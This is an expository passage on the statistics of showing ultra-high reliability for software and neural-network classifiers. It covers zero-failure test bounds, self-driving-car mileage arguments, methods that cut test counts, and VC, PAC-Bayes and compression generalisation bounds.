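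Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve reliability ever more slowly. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take ever longer to appear. In the test records of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it has not. This problem is at least as serious for a neural network, since retraining it to correct one mistake can change its output for any other input.

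Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output and each is wrong once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence. To verify that assumption, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would imply.

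Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different kind of statistics. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance that the system runs for another *t*₀ hours without failure is therefore one half. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without one. Under the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, which matches the rule of three.

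Supporting a lower bound than testing alone can would require strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has met the target in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it does so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing the target next time is still one in twelve. They accept that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but judge the improvement too small to reach the highest requirements.

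Both papers see a point in the strict targets. Littlewood and Strigini note that at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, which seems a reasonable requirement for one of the many systems on board. They also acknowledge that some complex products are extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from running many of them for years.

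### The same calculation for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-error rule to road deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

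Even that is optimistic, because a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that such a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving its advantage, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. If its death rate were only 5% lower, it would need to drive 215 billion miles. They conclude that developers cannot prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release. Less severe outcomes are more common, so they take less driving to assess. The required distance without a failure is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

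Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The Google fleet had logged only 1.3 million miles in 2015. A distance that looked impractical then is now within reach, but only through commercial service. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. With just that one death counted, the upper bound is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

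For more common outcomes, the upper bound is well below the human rate. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes, which gives an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. The bound describes an average over several years of changing software. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, caution that models with a constant failure rate may not hold when developers update the software or the surroundings change.

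### Where the argument does not apply

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, checking a system against the 10⁻⁹ target would take about 1.3 years if it receives one input a day, or 16 days if it receives one a month. They set the exception aside because flight controls read their sensors many times a second.

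Many protective classifiers are closer to the exception than to flight controls. A train would take 30 million hours to meet 30,000 obstacles, but a computer can process 30,000 test images of obstacles in minutes.

Labelled images are then the scarce resource. A network that handles 1,000 images a second would process the three billion in the last row of the table in 35 days. At ten seconds each, labelling them by hand would take over eight million hours, and somebody would still have to find three billion independent scenes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a related point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the simulation and the program that decides whether each output was correct.

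Littlewood and Strigini also explain that their earlier paper set no universal limit on what testing can support, although other writers had often cited it as proof that testing cannot support claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence that engineers can collect about it and the confidence they want. For example, a developer with three million suitable images can confirm a bound of 10⁻⁶ failures per demand.

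According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Research since 2025 has mostly looked for better ways to use tests and has not changed the underlying arithmetic. Car developers now prefer to test selected dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road, instead of driving at random. Zhao and colleagues argue that testers can infer little about the remaining risk from a car passing every planned scenario unless they know how often each scenario occurs on real roads. They define the probability of failure on a scenario drawn at random from actual driving, which is the true error with scenarios in place of images. In their models, neither scenario tests nor random driving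 is always better. Scenario tests may find more faults, but if those faults would appear only once in thousands of years, repairing them hardly improves safety.

Simulation can supply the random driving cheaply, but the estimates published so far are for much less reliable systems. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that an open-source driving program crashed about once every 240 miles in about 6,000 simulated test episodes, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the program the true positions of surrounding objects and states of the traffic lights, so the test measured its planning and bypassed the classifiers that would normally supply this information.

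Companies put vehicles into service before anyone can prove the lowest failure rates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the usual approach of starting with a small fleet and expanding it if nothing unexpected happens. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of the risk at each step. After any distance without a failure, an observer with no other evidence should expect a 91% chance of covering another tenth of that distance safely, but only a 50% chance of doubling it. The public bears this risk while the evidence accumulates, and Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a less strict requirement during that period as a social and political decision, which should not be justified by claiming more than the test results show.

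## Reducing the number of tests needed

The rule of three uses only the number of tests. Engineers usually also know how they developed the classifier, what scores it gives and which situations make it fail. Several methods use this knowledge to get a tighter upper bound from the same tests. These methods replace some of the tests with an assumption, and if it is false, the bound can be far too low even when every test result looks good.

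### Evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation assumed an observer with no prior knowledge. An assessor who knows something about the system can include that knowledge in the prior, the set of beliefs from which the calculation starts. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify such a detailed prior, and its shape heavily affects the answer when a test finds few or no failures. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

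Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. The assessor names an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the required rate *p*, and the probability θ that the system already meets this goal. In the worst case that these beliefs allow, the system fails at exactly the rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise at a rate just above *p*. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

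θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For 95% confidence and small rates, this gives

*n* ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than they are, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, because the method assigns the other 90% of the probability to the car being just slightly worse than human drivers.

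The formula also applies to images. Suppose an obstacle detector is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 10,000, and the goal in development was one in a million. A prior belief of 90% that the detector meets this goal reduces the test from 30,000 obstacles to about 7,500. A belief of 50% saves almost nothing, and a belief of 95% makes testing unnecessary, since the assessor already has the required confidence. The saving therefore depends on how high a θ the assessor can justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method's record, justifying 90% would take eight earlier projects that all met the goal, and somebody would have had to establish that each of them did.

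Zhao and colleagues base their 90% on simple safety monitors that can stop the car and contain no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. A neural classifier working alone has no such monitor to support that figure. They also warn that 95% confidence means something radically different here than it does in classical statistics, because it is a degree of belief that depends on the prior.

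No number of failure-free tests can support a claim below the goal ε, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect an error rate lower than that. Claims just above ε require many tests. With a 90% belief, the method needs more tests than the rule of three if the claimed bound *p* is less than about a third above ε.

A failure during the test can cancel the saving. If one death occurs and the limit is 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90% belief. The difference comes from the assumption that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, every car that meets the goal has this minimum rate. A death would then be so unlikely for such a car that it is strong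 evidence that the tested car doesn't meet the goal.

Recording what kind of failure occurred can make the result worse still. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvre, and so can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor sets a floor only for the total error rate, a single failure reduces the confidence to zero permanently, however many successes follow. This is because the stated beliefs allow for a good monitor that raises false alarms but never misses a danger, and one miss rules that monitor out. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of error, confidence can recover, but slowly. A monitor that fails once after 900 billion correct classifications needs about ten trillion more. If the log recorded only "one failure"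 without its kind, the same method would require about a thousandth as many, so poorer records would lead to a more optimistic conclusion even though the method is intended to be cautious.

Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that test results are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence first rises with the number of failure-free tests but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure starts to look like evidence that conditions stayed easy throughout.

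The method can also carry evidence over to new conditions. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and its manufacturer wants to make the same claim about another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, no further driving is necessary. At 99% certainty, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles, and at 80% they require 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this approach to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change the mix of rain, darkness and glare. Weather and traffic statistics help justify the belief that the new conditions are no harder.

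The method reduces the number of tests the most when the classifier makes no errors during testing. For most image classifiers, the main obstacle is that they make errors in any test large enough to be useful.

### Testing by region

A random test may leave parts of a network's behaviour unexamined. Gleirscher and colleagues proposed dividing the possible images into regions that the network handles in the same way, and testing until every region has been covered. They hoped this would avoid the huge samples that random testing needs to show that an error rate is small. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) works out the full method for the train's obstacle detector, a convolutional network, which processes an image through a series of filters.

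Two images belong to the same region, or equivalence class, if a chain of straight lines through the space of all possible images connects them and the network's classification stays the same along the chain. An algorithm assigns each training and validation image to an equivalence class. The images' labels then show which of these classes contain correct answers, missed obstacles or false alarms.

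The tests come in batches of random images, each large enough to include every known class at least once. The size of a batch follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. If an image falls into class *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of images needed to cover all the classes is

E(*X*) = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−*pᵢx*))] d*x*, from *x* = 0 to infinity,

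where the product runs over all classes.

No suitable set of railway images was available, so Peleska and colleagues illustrate the test with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, which makes 330 classes of error. They also assume that missed obstacles make up 2% of all images and false alarms another 2%. The expected number of images needed for every class to appear is then 52,617, but a batch of that size would often leave out a class, so the researchers use 90,000.

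They run five batches and calculate the share of missed obstacles in each. If the mean share is *m*, the standard deviation between batches is *s* and the number of batches is *w*, the upper bound is

*m* + *t* × *s*/√*w*.

The factor *t* comes from Student's distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few batches. For five batches and 99.9% confidence, *t* is 7.17. With *m* = 2.0% and *s* = 0.025 percentage points, the bound is about 2.1%.

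The whole test uses 450,000 images. Peleska and colleagues compare this with about 368,000 for a plain random test, but that figure is for an error rate of 4%. At 2%, a plain test with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and the same confidence needs about 188,000. Applying the ordinary calculation to all 450,000 images, without using regions, would also give a bound of about 2.1%. The method therefore saves no tests. The researchers say its advantage is evidence that the tests have exercised the whole network, which a random sample of images cannot provide.

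Peleska and colleagues also estimate how common a class could be and still go undiscovered in the test, by simulating the five batches with such a class included. A class containing one image in 10,000 would have appeared in every batch, but one containing one image in 100,000 could be absent from a batch. They conclude that any undiscovered class has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit, since 3/450,000 is 0.7 × 10⁻⁵.

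A real network may have far more than 330 classes, and covering a very rare class takes very large batches. The classes are also based on the network's answers rather than the correct ones. A chain of images that the network classifies as clear track could start with an empty track and end with a person on the track, so people still have to label the images to find the misses.

### Assuming a distribution for the scores

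Many classifiers calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. A test that records only right and wrong answers discards the score, although a correct answer far from the threshold is more reassuring than one close to it. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use the scores by assuming that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the scores for images with an obstacle have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is zero, the miss rate is

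Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

The test scores give estimates of μ and σ. To allow for error in these estimates, Günther and Liggesmeyer calculate a lower limit for μ and an upper limit for σ, find the miss rate for this unfavourable pair, and add the risk that either limit is wrong. They then choose the confidence levels of the two limits to minimise the total. The resulting bound is an estimate and is not mathematically guaranteed, because the calculation uses the observed scores where the proof requires an average over all possible tests. In simulations with normally distributed scores, the bound was too low in about six of every million cases.

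In one of their simulations, the estimated bound was 12.3% after 150 tests and 7.9% after 300. The classifier made 9 errors in the 150 tests and 16 in the 300, which give exact binomial bounds of about 10.3% and 8.0% with 95% confidence. At error rates this high, the assumption about the scores saves few tests or none.

At low error rates, the saving can be very large. Suppose 300 obstacle images give scores with a mean five standard deviations above the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the miss rate is below about 1.5 in a million with 95% confidence. A test that only counts misses would need about two million obstacle images without a miss to establish the same bound.

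But none of the 300 scores comes near the threshold, so the low rate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve in a range with no data. Suppose one obstacle in a thousand is half covered by snow, and the detector misses half of these. The true miss rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, over 300 times the calculated bound. About three-quarters of tests with 300 obstacles would include no such obstacle, and their scores would look normal.

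Günther and Liggesmeyer also try the method on a breast cancer database, using a linear classifier with a 3.2% error rate. The scores of the malignant samples pass a statistical test for normality, but those of the benign samples fail it. Scores must be normally distributed if the inputs are normally distributed and the classifier is linear, but a neural network that classifies camera images meets neither condition.

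### Regions proved correct

Formal verification proves that a network gives the same answer for every input in some region, usually all images that differ only slightly from a given one. If that answer is correct throughout the region, no test inside it can find an error.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, try to use formal verification proofs to lower an upper bound. In their example, a network makes 5 errors in 100 tests, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 12.2 percentage points to the observed error rate. They calculate that proofs covering a region with 21% of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, would halve this margin. Halving the margin with tests alone would take 400 tests instead of 100.

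The calculation overstates the gain. The probability that a random test image produces an error equals the true error, whether errors can occur anywhere or only in the remaining 79% of inputs. The error count therefore has the same distribution either way, so knowing about the region cannot halve a bound that uses only this count. For 5 errors in 100 tests, the exact binomial bound is 10.2% without any proof, which is lower than the 11.1% that the halved margin would give.

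Developers can still save labels by testing only outside the proved region. If the region contains a share *v* of the inputs and *n* tests outside it find no errors, the upper bound on the overall error is

(1 − *v*) × 3/*n*.

With *v* at 21%, a test that would otherwise take 30,000 images takes about 23,700. Reducing it to 3,000 would require a proof that covers 90% of all inputs.

Only sampling can show how large the proved share *v* is, but this sampling takes little effort, since a computer can check whether an image lies in the region. Walker and Lomuscio suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for *v*, and the risk that this interval is wrong then adds to the risk that the bound is wrong. Their work is theoretical, and they leave its practical use for later research. For camera images, *v* may be close to zero even after thousands of proofs, because a new photograph almost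 never falls inside a small region around an old one.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test than on the road and corrects for this afterwards. If a situation *x* occurs with probability P(*x*) on the road and Q(*x*) in the test, each failure in it gets a weight of P(*x*)/Q(*x*). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

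Suppose a pedestrian steps out in the dark on one journey in 10,000, and the car's detector misses 1% of these pedestrians but never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in a million journeys, so it takes ten million random journeys to see ten failures on average. If half of all simulated journeys include such a pedestrian, it takes only 2,000, which is 5,000 times fewer. Weighting each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, corrects for the extra pedestrians, so ten failures in 2,000 journeys still give an estimated failure rate of one in a million.

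The estimate is correct on average for any choice of Q that includes every situation in which the detector can fail, but the estimate from a single test can still be far too low. Suppose the detector also fails on one ordinary journey in 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then eleven times higher, but the 1,000 ordinary journeys in the test have only a 1% chance of revealing it. If they contain no failure, the rule of three can't give an upper bound below 0.3% for the failure rate on ordinary journeys. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for known dangers with few tests, but an upper bound must also account for unknown ones.

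Engineers can use earlier test results to choose which situations to test next. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly shifts testing towards situations like those that led to failures in the previous round. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied such methods to whole automated driving systems, and that these methods typically depend on validated simulation models or similarly detailed knowledge.

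### Simulated tests and machine labels

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on public roads. The simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that failures in the simulator match failures on the road. For a classifier, this depends on the images themselves, because it may recognise a computer-generated pedestrian and miss a real one in the same position.

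Developers can check how well a simulator matches reality by recreating real scenes in it. The real error rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of scenes that the classifier gets right in the simulator but wrong in reality. If *n* recreated scenes include no such case, the upper bound on this share is 3/*n*. Bounding the real error rate at 10⁻⁴ this way takes at least 30,000 real scenes with known answers, as many as testing the classifier directly. Simulation therefore saves no real tests without further assumptions about the simulator.

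Simulation can also supply labels that cannot be observed in real driving. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers replay the scene in simulation without the braking to find out whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

A similar calculation applies when a second, larger network labels the test images and people label only a random sample of them. Machine labels take little work to produce but are sometimes wrong, so the developers estimate the classifier's error from a very large number of them, then correct the estimate using the sample that people labelled.

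The correction saves many human labels when errors are common. Without it, a margin of half a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 9,700 human labels for a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time. If the machine labels correctly show for 99% of images whether the classifier was wrong, about 1,100 human labels are enough, because the correction varies much less from image to image than the error itself.

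Machine labels no longer reduce the number of human labels needed when the error rate must be very low. If both networks give the same wrong answer, the machine label hides the error. Showing that the share of such cases is at most 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 human-labelled examples with no such case among them. As with redundant programs, developers cannot multiply the two error rates, because the errors may not be independent.

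### Comparing the savings

Developers can cut the number of tests by a factor of a thousand or more only if they can justify an assumption about inputs they have not tested. The calculated reductions in the table come from the examples above, not from a trial on a working system.

| Method | Saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 69 million miles instead of 275 million (Zhao and colleagues) | A justified 90% belief that the system is 100 times better than required, and no failures |
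| Testing by region | None: 450,000 images instead of about 188,000 | The algorithm finds the network's classes, and there are few enough to cover |
| Normally distributed scores | None at error rates near 5%; about 7,000-fold at 1.5 in a million (calculated) | The scores follow the normal curve far beyond the observed range |
| Proved regions | Equal to the region's share of all inputs, such as 21% (calculated) | The network's answer is correct throughout the region |
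| Importance sampling | 5,000-fold (calculated) | The detector does not fail in situations that the test rarely includes |
| Simulation | Up to all real tests | Errors in the simulator match real ones |
| Machine labels checked by people | Ninefold at a 10% error rate; none at very low rates (calculated) | The human-labelled images are a random sample |

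## Bounding the error from the training data

Every bound so far has used labelled examples held out from training, which can be hard to spare. A hospital with 200 confirmed cases of a rare disease loses a quarter of its training data if it keeps 50 for a test. A training-set bound avoids this loss by using the same examples both to fit the network and to bound its true error. Many of these bounds also hold at once for every network that training could have produced, so developers can retrain as often as they like without invalidating the bound, as reusing a test set can.

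The error on the training data is usually lower than the true error, because training selects the settings that fit those particular examples. A training-set bound therefore adds a penalty:

true error ≤ training error + penalty.

The penalty rises with the network's complexity, *C*, and falls with the number of training examples, *n*. It is roughly √(*C*/*n*) if the network gets many training examples wrong, and roughly *C*/*n* if it gets none wrong.

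*C* arises in the same way as the correction for choosing the best of *m* tested versions, which gave a zero-error bound of ln(*m*/0.05)/*n*. Training also chooses a version by its results on the examples, but from far more versions. A network with 100,000 settings, each stored in 8 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 555,000, so the network would have to classify about 5.5 × 10¹¹ training examples without an error to get a bound of 10⁻⁶. Researchers have looked for ways to justify a smaller *C*.

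Delseny and colleagues list three reasons a learned model can be wrong. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answers, the training data are only a sample, and the algorithm may stop before it finds the best settings. A poor choice of model or an incomplete search shows up in the training error, so the penalty has to cover only the effect of the limited sample.

### The VC bound

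Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the oldest of these bounds in 1971. They measured complexity by what is now called the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of examples for which networks of a given design can produce every possible labelling. If a design can fit any labels on some set of 1,000 images, even random labels, a perfect score on those images is no evidence that the network has learned anything general.

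A standard form of the bound, with confidence 1 − δ, is

true error ≤ training error + √[(*d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/*n*].

For deep networks, *d* is usually at least as large as the number of settings. Suppose that a small network for reading digits has a VC dimension of 100,000, and that its developers want the true error to be within 10⁻⁵ of the training error. Without the logarithms, the calculation is

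*n* = *d*/(10⁻⁵)² = 10⁵/10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹⁵.

With the logarithms included, the number of examples needed is about 3 × 10¹⁶. It is this large mostly because of the square root, since making the gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples.

Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly, and a better formula then applies:

true error ≤ 2[*d* log₂(2e*n*/*d*) + log₂(2/δ)]/*n*.

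For the same *d*, an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ now takes about 5 × 10¹¹ examples, over 50,000 times fewer. A test on held-out data would take 300,000 examples.

No image collection comes close to these sizes. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the penalty in the square-root formula would be about 140 percentage points, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it vacuous. The penalty is large because the VC bound covers every network of the given design, including one that has memorised the training images and guesses on all others. The penalty is the same whichever network training finds, even though training may never find one like that.

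Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the trained network's settings. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated bounds of about 3 × 10⁸% for a network trained on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹% for one trained on CIFAR-10. Standard training keeps making the settings larger, which raises the bound without making the network any worse.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In a PAC-Bayes bound, the developers first choose a prior *Q*₀, a probability distribution over all possible settings, before they look at the data. Training then produces a second distribution, *Q*, concentrated on settings that work well. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from *Q*. Its most common version, which García-Pérez and colleagues also use, is called PAC-Bayes-kl. With confidence 1 − δ,

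kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) + ln(2√*n*/δ)]/*n*.

On the left, kl measures how far apart two error rates *p* and *q* are:

kl(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

On the right, KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) is the complexity penalty. It measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The term ln(2√*n*/δ) accounts for the confidence level and is small, about 9 for 60,000 examples at 95% confidence. The upper bound is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality.

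A PAC-Bayes bound, unlike one from conservative Bayesian inference, is valid for any prior chosen without the data, and a poor prior only makes the bound higher.

The penalty is large for neural networks because training must determine so many settings. Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, measured how much random noise could be added to the settings of several networks before their accuracy dropped by more than 3%. For a network with 4.2 million settings, the noise could have a standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 1 under the prior. Narrowing the standard deviation of one setting from 1 to 0.048 adds about 2.5 nats to the penalty, so the penalty for the whole network is nearly 11 million nats. With 60,000 training images, this gives an upper bound on the error of 947%.

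A smaller penalty still takes a great deal of data. If the training error is zero, kl(0‖*q*) is −ln(1 − *q*), which is almost equal to *q* for small error rates. The upper bound is then

[KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) + ln(2√*n*/δ)]/*n*.

With a penalty of 5,000 nats, an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the error at 95% confidence requires about 5 × 10⁹ training examples. A held-out test gives the same bound with 3 million examples if the classifier makes no errors on them. A penalty of 5,000 nats is realistic for a small network, since one of García-Pérez and colleagues' networks for reading digits had a penalty of about 3,900 nats.

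The figure of 5 × 10⁹ optimistically assumes that the penalty stays the same as the data grow. More examples determine the settings more precisely, so *Q* narrows and moves further from the prior. Reaching a very low error may also take a larger network. The amount of data required depends on how fast the penalty grows from, say, 5,000 nats at 60,000 examples. If 1,000 of the settings narrow in proportion to 1/√*n*, each tenfold increase in data adds about 1,150 nats, and the bound of 10⁻⁶ takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ examples. If the penalty grew in proportion to √*n*, the same bound would take 4 × 10¹⁴ examples. If it grew in proportion to *n*, no amount of data would be enough.

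García-Pérez and colleagues keep the penalty low by training the network to minimise the upper bound instead of only the training error. On MNIST, they train a distribution of networks whose average error is at most 33.5%, with 97.5% confidence. Networks drawn from this distribution get 16.3% of test images wrong on average, while the single network at its centre gets 9.6% wrong. An engineer would install the central network, but the bound covers only the average over random draws.

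On CIFAR-10, their lowest bound on the error is 73.8%, for a network with about 10,000 parameters. A network with 316,000 parameters had a bound of 75.8%. When they tried larger networks, training left the distribution at the prior, because learning anything would have raised the penalty by more than it lowered the training error.

García-Pérez and colleagues call these the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which can be true only of bounds whose priors were chosen without any data. They acknowledge that learning the prior from part of the training set gives tight bounds, and cite a 2021 paper by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that did this on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues had already published non-vacuous bounds in 2019 for compressed networks on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs.

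### Compression bounds

A trained network that fits in *b* bits is one of at most about 2ᵇ networks, and the correction for choosing among them is 0.69 nats per bit. Compressing the network therefore reduces the correction, which helps as long as the compressed version still makes few errors on the training data.

Sample compression instead reduces the number of examples that determine the network. Suppose that an algorithm can rebuild the network exactly from 500 of its 50,000 training examples. The other 49,500 then resemble a test set, because the network does not depend on them. However, the developers chose the 500 after seeing all the data, so they must correct for every other subset they might have chosen. The logarithm of the number of subsets is

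ln C(50,000, 500) ≈ 2,800.

If the network makes no errors on the other 49,500 examples, the upper bound on its error is about 5.5% with 95% confidence. If the developers had drawn the 500 examples at random, they would need no correction, and the bound would be 0.006%. Choosing the examples cleverly would have to improve the network a great deal to make up for this difference.

### Certifying one network through another

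A compressed network is rarely the one that engineers want to install. Bazinet and colleagues therefore use it as a surrogate, a stand-in that is simple enough for a low bound. If the surrogate and the installed network give different answers on a share *D* of all inputs, their true errors differ by at most *D*. The upper bound for the installed network is then

bound on the surrogate's error + bound on *D*.

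Estimating *D* takes new images but no labels, because it only matters whether the two networks agree.

Bazinet and colleagues tried this on a network for MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and one for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. They kept about 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images out of training to measure disagreement. They made one type of surrogate by training a network on part of the data and then applying a correction that fits in about 40 bytes. On MNIST, the upper bound on this surrogate's error was 2.45%, and disagreement added one percentage point, for a total of 3.45% with 99% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the total was 35.1%. Disagreement contributed about 15 points of that, more than twice the test error of the network they wanted to certify.

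Their lowest bounds, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. As Bazinet and colleagues point out, the bound for such a surrogate is a test-set bound, with no penalty for complexity. When an algorithm selected the subset instead, the lowest bounds were 21.5% and 81.7%. A different method, Pick-To-Learn, builds up the subset during training by adding examples that the network handles badly, and its bounds were 3.9% and 57.1%.

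MNIST and CIFAR-10 are labelled, so the researchers could also have used the disagreement test's images as an ordinary test set. At the same error rates, counting the installed network's mistakes on them would give upper bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4% with 99% confidence. Surrogates are therefore worth considering only when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are scarce.

One such case arises when developers shrink a network that has already passed a test, as they often do to fit it on the onboard computer. Shrinking changes some of the network's answers, so the original bound no longer applies. Suppose the original has an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, and the two versions agree on all of 300,000 new unlabelled images. The smaller version then has an upper bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, with at least 90% confidence if the original bound and the bound on disagreement each have 95%. Bazinet and colleagues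 tried this with two language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative. After they reduced each setting to 4 bits, the upper bound on disagreement was about 2%. That would be too high for a detector with a limit of 10⁻⁴, but a team could try milder compression until the versions agree closely enough.

The same calculation applies when developers retrain a tested network on all their data, including the former test images. The new network may well be better, but the bound on its error is the old network's bound plus the rate at which the two networks disagree.

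### Bounds that ignore the trained network

Two recent papers report non-vacuous bounds for large, unmodified networks. Both calculate the penalty from how the training data are spread out, without using any property of the network.

Than and Phan divide the space of possible images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. Their penalty depends on these counts and on a few chosen constants. Their bounds for 30 ImageNet networks range from 30% to 56%, with a stated confidence of 95%. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they describe these bounds as the first non-vacuous guarantee at such a scale for unaltered networks.

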